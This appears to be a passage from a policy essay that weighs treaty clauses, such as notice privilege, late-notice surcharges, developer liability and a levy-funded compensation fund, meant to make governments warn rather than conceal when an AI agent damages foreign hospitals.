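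**Limits on using the notice as evidence.** If the notice could not be used as evidence, Canada could still use the hospitals' own records, which its investigators would now know how to read. A notifying state could abuse this protection by attaching every embarrassing document to the notice to keep them all from a tribunal. The American cyberattack law addresses this well by covering only material written for the notice. A broader clause could also exclude everything Canada found because of the notice. That would return Canada's chance of success to about 5 per cent and cut the expected cost of warning to $1 million, below the cost of silence. The hospitals would bear $19 million of their $20 million loss on average, compared with $57 million of $60 million under silence, so they would be better off even though the result may look unjust. Canada would also have to pass a law to stop patients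 from quoting the notice in an Ontario court.

**A higher payment for late notice** is the first clause in the table that makes silence cost more than warning, but it is also the easiest to draft badly. Suppose the payment triples after 72 hours and an official learns of the intrusion in hour 80. A late warning would then cost $18 million on average and silence $9 million, so she would have a reason to hide the intrusion. A surcharge that grows by, say, 10 per cent a day avoids this, because a warning one day late would cost $6.6 million, still less than silence.

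The start of the reporting period matters as much. If it starts when the government learns of the incident, the government is better off not asking its companies questions. If it starts when the company finds out, the government is held responsible for the company's delay and so has a reason to pass a reporting law. Officials might respond by sending vague alerts about everything to meet the deadline. The agreement would therefore need to set minimum contents for an alert, perhaps the system affected, the time of entry and what the agent changed.

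If the developer pays first and the US government gives a warning, the hospitals would get $15 million from the company and argue with the government only about the last $5 million. The government would then have little to lose by warning Ottawa. But a company that is strictly liable up to $15 million would pay the full amount if it reported the incident to the government, while staying silent would cost it $1.5 million on average. Removing the limit for companies that conceal incidents would raise the average cost of silence to $6 million, which is still less than the cost of reporting. If log inspections also raised the chance of discovery to 30 per cent, silence would cost $18 million on average, more than reporting.

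Companies could abuse the clause by running their tests through a subsidiary with no money, so the clause should also apply to the parent company that controls the work, and it should require insurance. It also needs a rule for models that one company builds and another adapts. As with state-owned reactors, the clause helps least when the state owns the developer.

A fund paid for by a levy on developers could cover the hospitals' last $5 million and cases in which nobody finds the source. If the fund replaced the claim against the US government, both figures in the table's last row would fall to zero, and officials would have no financial reason to warn anyone. The fund should therefore keep the right to recover money from a government that stayed silent, but waive it for one that warned in time. The government would then pay $6.75 million if it stayed silent and nothing if it warned.

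Claimants are more likely to be the abusers here. A hospital hit by ordinary criminal ransomware would gain by blaming an AI agent, and one that had left an old server unpatched would prefer not to disclose it. An independent examiner would need to see both the hospital's and the developer's records, and hospitals may dislike that as much as developers do.

Canada and the United States could plausibly negotiate terms like these. Between the United States and China, the first clause and a narrow version of the second might fit into the new channel's operating rules, since they require no money and no court. The other three need a tribunal, an insurance requirement and a levy, and Trump has declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". A Chinese official probably fears a bill for damages less than an alert being used to justify the next round of chip controls, and even the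 two modest clauses would not address that. A promise that neither government will restrict trade because of an alert alone would be more useful for that channel. It would be hard to enforce, because a government can nearly always find another reason for an export ban.
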